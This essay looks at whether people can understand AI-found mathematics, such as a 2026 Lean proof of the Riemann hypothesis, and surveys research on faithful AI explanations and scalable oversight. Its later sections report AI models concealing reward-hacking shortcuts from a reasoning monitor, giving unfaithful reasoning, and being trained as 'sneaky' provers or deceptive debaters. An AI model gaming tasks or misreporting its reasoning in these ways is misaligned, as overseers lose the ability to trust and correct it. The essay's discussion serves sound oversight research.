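The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's zeros lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2, except for a well-understood series at the negative even numbers.

The Riemann hypothesis matters partly because it limits the error in estimates of how many primes lie below a given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard formula is off by about 38,000. The hypothesis guarantees that the error there is no more than about 1.1 million, and that it stays comparably small however far one counts. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this is the best possible control over the count.

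The proof that appeared in November 2026 is a harder test of the second premise than a board game. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years, and this one draws on far more theory than chess or Go. The machine that helped find it can also write English, which AlphaGo could not.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, about relatives of the zeta function that keep track of, for instance, the primes ending in 7. Alpöge posted a four-page note and the proof, which was 175,187 files of code for the proof assistant Lean. The files contain about 17 million lines, probably more Lean code than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic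 mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). There was no explanatory paper, because written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

Experts usually need months to check a proof of this importance. This time they needed about a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they confirmed:

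- The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people tried it and got the same result.
- The code proves that statement and not some similar one. Two independent tools agreed on this.
- The proof is valid. Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it.

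One of those programs, con-leche, comes with its own formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes writing it in a year when AI systems had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, although Breitner had never seen one try without being asked.

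Two mathematicians also published their own detailed checks, Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* and Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the same AI that helped find the proof. The checkers are ordinary programs that anybody can run, so the results don't rely only on Claude's judgment of the proof.

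Alpöge had predicted, on intuition, that the argument would become much simpler, probably at once. Five days later, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof in two editions, a readable one of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Both prove the same theorems as the original. Rubinstein ran six checkers on the compact edition, which took five hours and found nothing wrong.

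Suppose someone reads a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, with no days off:

| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 17 million | about 16 years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | about 104 days |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | about 26 days |

Within a week, a proof that would have taken much of a career to read became one that a determined person could read in a month. At least 99 per cent of the original length was unnecessary. This is a good reason not to conclude that a machine's answer is beyond people just because its first version is long.

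Another recent case shows that a proof's line count is a poor measure of how well people understand it. Specialists have understood Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for decades. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude spent 11 days translating it into Lean and produced 13 million lines, or about 100,000 for every page. The Lean version is longer partly because Wiles could cite other people's theorems, while a Lean proof has to include proofs of everything that isn't already in Lean's library.

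A person could also read every line of the proof without understanding it. For example, adding up the odd numbers in order always gives a square (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on). To prove it, suppose the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the pattern continues. A reader can check this in ten seconds and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. A second reader might see an n-by-n square of dots grow into the next larger square when an L-shaped border of 2n + 1 dots is added along two sides. The algebra is the same, but the second reader could have predicted the theorem. Somebody who spent 26 days reading the compact edition might be in the first reader's position 76,000 times over.

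### The parts that people can explain

People know something about where the proof came from. In a note quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge writes that the argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov was working on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, in which certain polynomials replace whole numbers and the problem reduces to counting the points on a curve.

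Stepanov's trick was to build a helper polynomial that is zero many times over at every one of those points. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If each of N points is a zero repeated m times, then N × m can't be more than d, so N is at most d/m. With a degree of 1,200 and zeros repeated 100 times, there can be at most 12 points, whereas without the repetition the limit would be 1,200.

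Mathematicians check whether a polynomial has a repeated zero by differentiating it, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. According to Alpöge, Claude got round this with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link imitates one repetition. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X links, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

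Alpöge also wrote that he had chosen which two ideas to combine, and in what setting, before Claude "far outpaced" him. So the first premise of the three-step argument, that no human could have produced the result, may not be true of this proof. A human produced part of it, and nobody knows whether people would have found the rest in another fifty years.

An outline like this is much less than an explanation. The most serious attempt at a full one is a working guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems, Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first version came out the day after the announcement and had 164 pages. The second came out a day later and had 265. The guide covers only the original hypothesis, and Rubinstein argues in two stages:

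1. The Riemann hypothesis follows from an inequality called (M), together with two estimates about Dirichlet characters, which are repeating patterns that sort numbers by their remainders. Rubinstein proves the estimates from published theorems.
2. (M) puts an upper limit on a weighted sum over the powers of primes. Rubinstein doesn't prove it, but reduces it to thirteen numbered hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. He doesn't fully prove any of the thirteen.

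The Lean proof has no such gaps, so the theorem isn't in doubt. But a careful reader of the guide could explain only why (M) implies the Riemann hypothesis and what would be enough to establish (M). What remains unexplained is in the thirteen hypotheses, and may well be most of the difficulty. Still, people can already state the missing pieces in familiar terms, whereas McGinn's armadillos can't even state the arithmetic they are unable to learn.

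The proof's breadth is probably a large part of the problem. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics and found that the Riemann proof was the broadest. Its steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between steps joined two different fields. These figures are rough, because Zador isn't a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically, partly by file name. But they are consistent with the description given by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who, Torres reports, said the argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. As far as anybody can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. If so, specialists might understand it together, each knowing a part, as physicists understand the Higgs boson.

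On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into Cambridge's main mathematics lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The turnout suggests interest in the proof more than understanding of it. The Lean and Mathlib communities had ended their certificate by looking forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas, but in early December that work had barely begun.

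### Should anyone publish a proof they don't understand?

The number theorist Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." McBurnett (2026) quotes the remark with approval in *After the heroes*. It is striking from Buzzard, who had published the four questions that the communities used to check the proof and has spent years persuading mathematicians to trust Lean.

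Brian Conrad, another number theorist, criticized Alpöge, telling the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. There used to be a very good reason to expect authors to understand their proofs, because that understanding was the main evidence that a long proof was right. Anyone who published without it was asking other experts to spend months looking for mistakes. Lean removed most of that work, but experts still have to explain the proof, and Conrad could fairly say that this used to be the author's job.

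In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) disagreed with Conrad, asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash if he didn't understand everything in it. The blogger argued that a proof once could not exist unless its author understood it, but that now it can. The post borrows the mathematician Daniel Litt's comparison of mathematics to the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. In this analogy, Alpöge found the book containing the proof and took it off the shelf, and now everyone can try to read it. After a reader objected, the blogger agreed that this made Alpöge sound too passive and admitted to not knowing how to judge the achievement.

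Another reader mentioned the classification of finite simple groups, a twentieth-century theorem that mathematicians accept although no one person understands all of its enormous proof. The precedent is useful but inexact, because mathematicians wrote that proof in hundreds of papers, each with an author who could answer questions about it, while some of Alpöge's 175,187 files have probably never had a human reader.

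Philosophers have objected to calling the code a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs are special in mathematics because they give people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anybody's word. In principle, a person can check every step alone. To serve this purpose, a proof has to be something that mathematicians can grasp and share. De Toffoli and Duede admit that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes. Philosophers usually explain why such proofs are still convincing by saying that they could be turned into formal ones, which makes the formal proof look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of machine-made formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider this ideal.

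They are right that mathematicians want more than certainty. Their argument about trust is weaker, because it resembles Tymoczko's complaint about the four-colour theorem and has the same answer. Someone who runs a checker on their own computer is trusting a machine, but doesn't have to take anyone's word. The 26-day edition also makes it possible, though unappealing, to check the steps alone. Mathematicians could adopt the stricter definition, but they would know no more or less than before. They would have to say that they know the Riemann hypothesis is true but have no proof of it.

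Tao offers a way to avoid arguing over the word. In the August 2026 essay, written before any of this happened, Tao divides the solution of a mathematical problem into five stages:

1. **Generation.** A person or a machine produces a proof.
2. **Verification.** Someone establishes that it is correct.
3. **Exposition.** Someone writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. **Digestion.** Other mathematicians referee it, accept it and use it in their own work.
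5. **Canonicalization.** The result enters the textbooks, in its natural generality and with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

The last stage is the slowest, and Tao considers it the most valuable. Fermat's Last Theorem has been through most of the stages. The Riemann proof went through the first two almost at once and, in early December, was somewhere in the third. Tao expected such delays, which he called "proof indigestion," because machines would produce proofs faster than people could check them, and people would check them faster than anyone could write them up.

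Tao also proposed that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. This is close to Conrad's view but compatible with the reply on the Persiflage blog, which ends with the announcement that work on the hypothesis can now begin. Alpöge seems to agree, since he called the release only a step and promised to explain the argument and write it up properly. The main remaining dispute is whether he should have withheld the code until then. It is hard to see how that would have helped, because the shortened version appeared only after other people had the long one.

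### Results that people took up within days

Other AI results have moved through Tao's stages much faster. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. The conjecture is about how many pairs of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart, given the total number of points. Four points can form at most five such pairs, by making two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős believed that the maximum number of pairs could grow only very slightly faster than the number of points. Any mystery about the disproof did not last long. Mathematicians had begun to reuse its method within about a week, and people can't usually adapt a method to a new problem without some idea of how it works.

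A few weeks later, Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, after more than a century of failed attempts (Weinreich, 2026, *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*). The conjecture was that if a map made of polynomials can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. Anybody who knows some calculus can check such a counterexample by computing one determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Seeing where this one came from is much harder. Even so, tens of follow-up papers appeared within a week.

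Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, doubts that this counts as human understanding. AI helped write many of the follow-up papers, and when Tao published a "digestion" of the counterexample, he disclosed that he was reporting ideas he had got from an AI. Weinreich compares this to an old chess trick in which a novice plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but only by relaying the grandmasters' moves.

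The comparison is a fair warning about Rubinstein's guide, or any other explanation that people write with a machine's help. It also suggests a way to check whether someone understands the explanation. The novice is lost if one grandmaster leaves the room, but a mathematician who has understood an explanation can keep answering questions without the AI, whoever wrote the explanation. Tao's requirement of an expert-level talk would test this, provided the audience asked hard questions.

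By contrast, the first write-up of a result about the Euler equations, which describe the flow of a fluid without friction, was barely readable. Tao complains that AI systems dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the most interesting ones, sometimes obscuring them. He expects this to improve. Until it does, a proof can baffle readers because it is badly written, even when its ideas are quite ordinary.

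### Do machines prove things in a foreign style?

Machine proofs may be hard to read because machines prove things differently from people. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* with three AI models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model proved all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* and could cite only definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. Opus proved the full set three times.

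Li and colleagues then compared the citations with those in Thomas Heath's English edition. To measure similarity, they divided the number of sources that two proofs share by the number that appear in either. If Heath cites four sources, a model cites six, and three are the same, there are seven different sources, so the similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43. The similarity averaged about 0.68 between two Opus proofs of the same proposition and about 0.37 between an Opus proof and Heath's.

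The models tended to argue from first principles instead of citing theorems that had already been proved. About 40 per cent of their citations were to definitions, axioms and the like, compared with 13 per cent of Heath's. Their proofs were also longer, averaging between 375 and 702 words, against Heath's 314.

This sounds more irritating than mysterious. In about two thirds of cases, Opus took the same logical route as Heath but cited in more or less detail. It took a different route in about 27 per cent. That proportion rose with difficulty, from 10 per cent for the propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69 per cent for those with the longest, so machine proofs of very hard theorems might look stranger still. A more capable model doesn't necessarily write stranger proofs, though. Fable and GPT-6 Astra are both more capable than Opus, but Fable took a different route in only 34 of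 the 465 propositions (7 per cent), while Astra did so in 161 (35 per cent).

Li and colleagues had only one human text, so they could not tell whether two human authors would have differed just as much. The models' training data surely included Euclid, and nobody tested whether readers found the models' proofs harder to follow. The habit of starting from the beginning may explain how a 76,000-line proof could first appear as 17 million lines, but nobody has shown this.

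### How long does the magic last?

The Riemann proof was clearly magical in the weak sense, because almost nobody thought it possible so soon. Zador recounts that in March 2026 Tao predicted a solution would probably require either new mathematics or a link between previously unconnected fields. In October, Tao said on a podcast that the Riemann hypothesis was still beyond AI, and suggested that people and AI might make further progress together around 2050. Alpöge announced the proof five weeks later. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. When someone asked Claude itself to forecast a proof within 40 days, it put the chance at 0.05 per cent.

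Within a week, traders on a prediction market raised their estimate of the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5 per cent to more than 50. Mowshowitz thinks this was an overreaction, and it may have been, but the traders had plainly stopped regarding such results as impossible, and they did not need to understand the proof to do so.

Alpöge, who knew more about the proof than anyone, wrote that Claude had left him "in awe", citing the chain of √X theta lifts as an example. Most people would feel nothing on reading that line, but it astonished Alpöge because he knew enough to see how strange it was, much as Clarke's chemist would have been more amazed by the uranium than a farmhand would be. He then added in brackets, "And yet, what else could it be?", so he seems to have gone from amazement to finding the idea obvious within a sentence.

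None of these cases provides good evidence of magic in the strong sense. Mathematicians were soon using the unit distance method and the Jacobian counterexample, and the Riemann proof relies heavily on theorems that people had already proved and published. Two weeks is too short a time to find out whether the proof has some part that nobody will ever understand. But the signs so far suggest otherwise, because the proof has become much shorter and people can say what they don't yet understand.

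These results differ most in the middle sense. The unit distance disproof was magical in this sense for about a week at most. The Jacobian counterexample may have stayed magical for longer, since people could check it before they could explain how anyone would think of it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' move 37, which seems right as a description of the shock. But Go players could explain move 37 with ideas they already taught to beginners, whereas Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the ideas from the Riemann proof. If Aaronson is right, the proof will remain magical in the middle sense for years, though a little less so each time someone finds a readable proof of one of Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses.

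## Would the machine's own explanation be true?

Many people who expect to understand a superhuman machine's results assume that the machine will explain them. AlphaGo could not explain its moves, but current AI systems write fluent explanations of almost anything. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, warns that "fluency is not transparency", since ordinary language can make an argument persuasive without making it valid. Even a valid explanation of a result may have nothing to do with how the machine reached it.

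In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate sum while another calculated the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, where 6 + 9 makes 15 and you carry the 1. That method correctly explains why the sum is 95, but the model hadn't used it.

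A *faithful explanation* gives the real grounds of a result or decision, rather than a story that merely satisfies the listener. Some stage mind-readers peek at a number that a spectator has secretly written down, name it, and claim to have read it from tiny movements of the spectator's face. To people who believe this, the trick no longer looks impossible, but they understand it no better than before. They may be worse off than someone who is still baffled, because they have stopped looking for the answer. A sceptic could test the story by covering the spectator's face and seeing whether the mind-reader still gets the number.

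Faithfulness hardly matters for a theorem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the machine found it, but it matters much more for advice that people can't check. Suppose a machine recommends giving a kidney to one patient rather than another, and says the first is more likely to survive for ten years. If the machine actually ranked the patients by postcode, its explanation gives the doctors no reason to follow the recommendation.

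The same distinction clears up a disagreement about AlphaGo's move 37. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write that nobody yet understands the general concept behind the move. Go teachers, however, have a good explanation of it. Both can be right, because the teachers explain why the move was strong, while Hewitt and colleagues want to know what pattern in AlphaGo's network led to it.

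### The diamond in the vault

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described the problem of getting a machine to report what it knows. Their paper, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, so people still see a diamond on the screen. The AI predicts events in the vault well enough that it has information about the theft somewhere inside it, so its owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

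They could train an extra part of the system, a "reporter", to answer such questions. For training they need questions to which people already know the answers. But two very different reporters would do equally well on these:

- One translates the system's own information into English.
- The other works out what a person watching the screen would believe, and reports that.

If people are right about all 10,000 training cases, both reporters get a perfect score. They disagree only when people are mistaken, and people can't provide correct answers for those cases. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many methods for favouring the first reporter and found that each could fail.

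The second reporter would be very good at making a machine seem unmagical, because it calculates what its users would find believable and always gives them that account. Training a model on people's ratings of its explanations creates a similar risk, since raters can reward true explanations only as far as they can tell which ones are true.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to try to understand how the model reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether such reasoning was accurate. They showed models a series of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A), followed by a new question. The models became more likely to choose (A), even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons for it without mentioning the pattern.

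Those were early models, but a more recent case shows how training can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting credit for a task without really doing it. The model failed to mention 11.2 per cent of its shortcuts at the start and, according to the passage quoted in Cheng's *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

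Meanwhile, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half when it had increased.

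The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning was useful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Avoiding the penalty may not be enough, because a model can also do work that it never writes down, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59.

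### Can an explanation be completely faithful?

Perhaps researchers could stop relying on the model's own account and work out a complete explanation of its behaviour themselves. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that this has a limit. By their theorem, four conditions can't all hold at once:

1. The AI works in a complex environment, where the right answers are not simple functions of the questions.
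2. It performs well.
3. People can understand the explanation.
4. The explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a computer could use it to calculate the probability of every answer the AI might give.

"Understand" is hard to define mathematically, so Suzuki and Wang replace the third condition with a weaker one, that the explanation is short. If even a short explanation is impossible, so is one that people can understand.

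Let x be a question, y an answer, and Q(y | x) the probability that the AI gives that answer. Let E be the length of the explanation in bits. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Then

−log₂ Q(y | x) + E + 2 log₂(E + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI or the question.

The proof treats the explanation as part of a program for producing the answer. Because the explanation is completely faithful, a computer can use it to find the probability of every answer, and can then give the likely answers short codewords. If four answers have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, for instance, it can use the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. An answer with probability Q needs a codeword of about −log₂ Q bits. Anyone who has the question, the explanation, the codeword and a fixed decoding program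 can reconstruct the answer. These pieces therefore make up a program that produces y from x, and by definition no such program is shorter than C(y | x). (The logarithm of E in the formula pays for marking where the explanation ends and the codeword begins.)

Suppose the right answer has a complexity of a million bits, and the AI is good enough to give it a probability of about one in a thousand. The codeword is then only about ten bits long, so the explanation must supply nearly all of the million bits.

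The proof is convincing, but the limit is less restrictive than it sounds. A program can always contain the answer itself, so C(y | x) is never much larger than the length of the answer. For a 300-word reply, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than 300 words, and for a yes-or-no decision about a loan it requires almost none. Applying the same proof to thousands of questions at once would give a stronger limit, because one explanation of the whole system would have to account for all the answers.

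Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't account for running time, as Suzuki and Wang acknowledge. A short program could find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by listing every possible text until Lean accepted one, though this would take far too long to be practical. Some proof of the hypothesis is therefore simple by this measure, however hard it is to find or follow.

When a model's weights are public, people already have one completely faithful explanation of it, the weights themselves. Suzuki and Wang calculate that even a small model, with seven billion weights stored at four bits each, takes up 28 billion bits. A person reading day and night gets through about four billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take about seven years. That explanation is therefore unreadable, but a shorter faithful one may still be possible.

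The theorem also does not rule out partial explanations. A bank customer may only want to know whether an extra £5,000 of income would have changed the decision. A true answer can be one word long, even though it reveals almost nothing about how the bank's system treats other customers. Suzuki and Wang recommend partial explanations, and conclude that rules for AI should assume that explanations will always be incomplete. They leave it to later work to measure how faithful a partial explanation is. Someone also has to decide which part to explain, and if the machine decides, it may leave out the reasons its users most need to know.

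### Concepts with no human name

An explanation could also fail because human languages have no words for the concepts the machine uses. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that language models may contain stable concepts for which people have no adequate equivalent, which they call "xeno-representations". The concept of a mermaid doesn't count, since anyone who knows what women and fish are can understand it. Their hypothetical example is a feature inside a model that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. People might call all of these "violated expectations", but the model might be using a more exact pattern than that phrase describes.

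Pierucci and colleagues base part of their case on a counting argument. If a network had infinitely many possible internal states, there would be uncountably many ways to divide the states into two groups, but only countably many finite descriptions, so some divisions would have no description. This is correct but proves little. The same argument shows that most sets of whole numbers have no finite description, yet people can still learn arithmetic. They accept that most of the divisions correspond to nothing meaningful in the model, and that a real network has only finitely many states.

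Pierucci and colleagues make a better point about how researchers search for concepts in a network. Researchers usually start with a concept they can already name, such as truth or refusal, and look for activity that goes with it. This method finds familiar concepts whether or not the network also contains unfamiliar ones. Pierucci and colleagues propose starting from the network instead. Researchers would look for a pattern of activity that recurs across many contexts and changes the model's behaviour in a consistent way when strengthened or suppressed, but that no description reliably fits. They could then locate and control a concept without knowing what it meant.

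This is a proposal for research, and Pierucci and colleagues leave open whether any such concepts exist. A strange-looking pattern may also be familiar to someone with the right knowledge. Park describes a small network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. Researchers found that it added numbers by turning them into rotations around a circle, a method nobody had taught it. They could recognise this only because they already knew about Fourier transforms, which break patterns down into waves.

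Even a concept that nobody recognises isn't necessarily magical in the strong sense. "No human equivalent" could mean that people don't have the concept yet or that they never could, and only the second would be cognitive closure. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles seem to have learned some new ideas from them.

### New words for what machines know

When people need to talk about a new idea, they often invent a word for it, as they did with "doomscrolling". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose doing the same for machines. They argue that relying on longer descriptions in existing words, as a critic might suggest, would be clumsy. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one each time, and could not easily talk about courthouses and houseboats. They also think a label such as "machine good" would remind people that a model's standard for a good answer may differ from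 their own.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later tested the idea on Gemma, a small language model from Google. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. They added a new word and adjusted only its numbers until requests using the word produced the kind of answer they wanted. They did this for seven kinds of answer, with 2,100 examples of each.

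Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what the new words meant. It had never been given a definition of any of them, but it could often give a useful description. To test a description, they put it into the request in place of the new word and checked whether the model behaved the same way. The table shows how far each version of the request moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the training examples. A score over 100 per cent means the model went further than the examples.

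| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Using "like" a lot | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven kinds | 92% | 83% | 39% |

(A second model wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to a list of questions.)

In an informal trial, researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that meant "one sentence long", and its list included "lack". When they then asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The effect was stronger in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. The two models apparently shared a meaning of "lack" that English speakers would not guess.

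The trial also shows a weakness in the test, which measures whether a description works on a machine, not whether a person learns anything from it. The description "Lack" produced about 65 per cent of the intended change in Gemma, though people could learn almost nothing from it. The description for wrong answers scored 127 per cent, but it was a request for things like random characters and unfinished sentences, and few readers would realise it stood for ordinary incorrect answers.

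Most of the new words also stood for ideas that people already had. The closest to a machine's own concept was a word for answers that a stronger model, Gemini, would rate as more probable. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 per cent when the researchers gave it five examples instead. Researchers have therefore shown that a new word can convey a concept like this to a model, but they have not shown that people can learn a model's concepts this way.

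### The model as a teacher

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest that the model should do the teaching. It would track what the student knew, notice confusion, and choose ideas just beyond what the student could manage alone. They imagine a talking AlphaZero that gives a new chess idea a name such as "super_chess_37", sets puzzles about it and answers questions. This might well work better than the real study, in which grandmasters had to learn from moves alone. But Kim and colleagues describe their examples as hypothetical and did not test any on students.

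They also admit that the method depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive one could teach a false account of itself, and a student could pass every test having learned only that account. As a partial safeguard, they propose questioning a model while changing its internal activity, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. If the model gives a reason for an answer, researchers could suppress the activity that seems to correspond to that reason and see whether the answer changes. This is the same kind of test as covering the spectator's face, applied inside the network. It would work only if the researchers had identified the right activity.

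### Training models to write what people can check

Another approach is to make the machine's answer easier to check, without finding out how the machine reached it. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model to write solutions to school mathematics problems and a much smaller model to judge them. The large model was rewarded for getting the small model to accept correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. Training on both kinds of solution then made the small model harder to fool.

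People given little time also became better at checking the helpful solutions as training went on, although only the small model had acted as judge during training. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check. However, the helpful model was less accurate than one trained for accuracy alone, and people became worse at spotting the sneaky model's mistakes. Training also relied on known answers, which would not exist for a superhuman machine's hardest results.

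Park would go further and require AI systems to state the claims behind important decisions in a form that a program can check. Proof would then replace persuasion where the subject allows it. But an automated attempt to put the 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture into Lean failed because the system filled gaps with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing.

### Debate before a human judge

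Where no proof is possible, a second machine might help people find the flaws in the first one's explanation. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which wins. Suppose one supports its answer with an argument of a million steps, and the other claims there is a mistake. The first divides the argument in half, and the second chooses the half with the mistake. After twenty rounds, a single step remains, and the judge can check it without reading the others. As in an interactive proof, the judge can in principle reach the right answer to a question far beyond their ability. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, because the liar has to defend every step while the opponent has to find only one bad step.

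In experiments, debate has helped judges answer correctly when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. The debaters could show short quotations that a program had checked against the story, which gave the judges some solid evidence. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports a similar benefit with AI judges when only the debaters could see the text, but mixed results when the judges had the same information and were less capable. People facing a superhuman machine would be closer to the position of those less capable judges.

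Debate can fail even if one side is honest and very capable. Beth Barnes and Christiano described the main difficulty in 2020. A dishonest debater may split a false claim into a hundred smaller ones so that exactly one is false and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't point to the mistake. Any one of the smaller claims will look 99 per cent likely to be true to a judge who examines it.

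In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The opponent gives a probability for each claim instead of having to find the false one, and the first debater has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. They proved that an honest debater can win without needing far more computing power than the opponent, provided that the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The proof applies to idealised debaters, and many real arguments may not meet the condition.

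A debate also doesn't require either side to reveal how it reached its answer, so the winner's case may be a sound explanation of the result without describing how the machine got there. In the vault example, this might not matter, because an honest debater could tell people to look behind the picture, and they would see for themselves that the diamond was gone. Debate would help much less if the evidence involved a concept that neither debater could explain to the judge.
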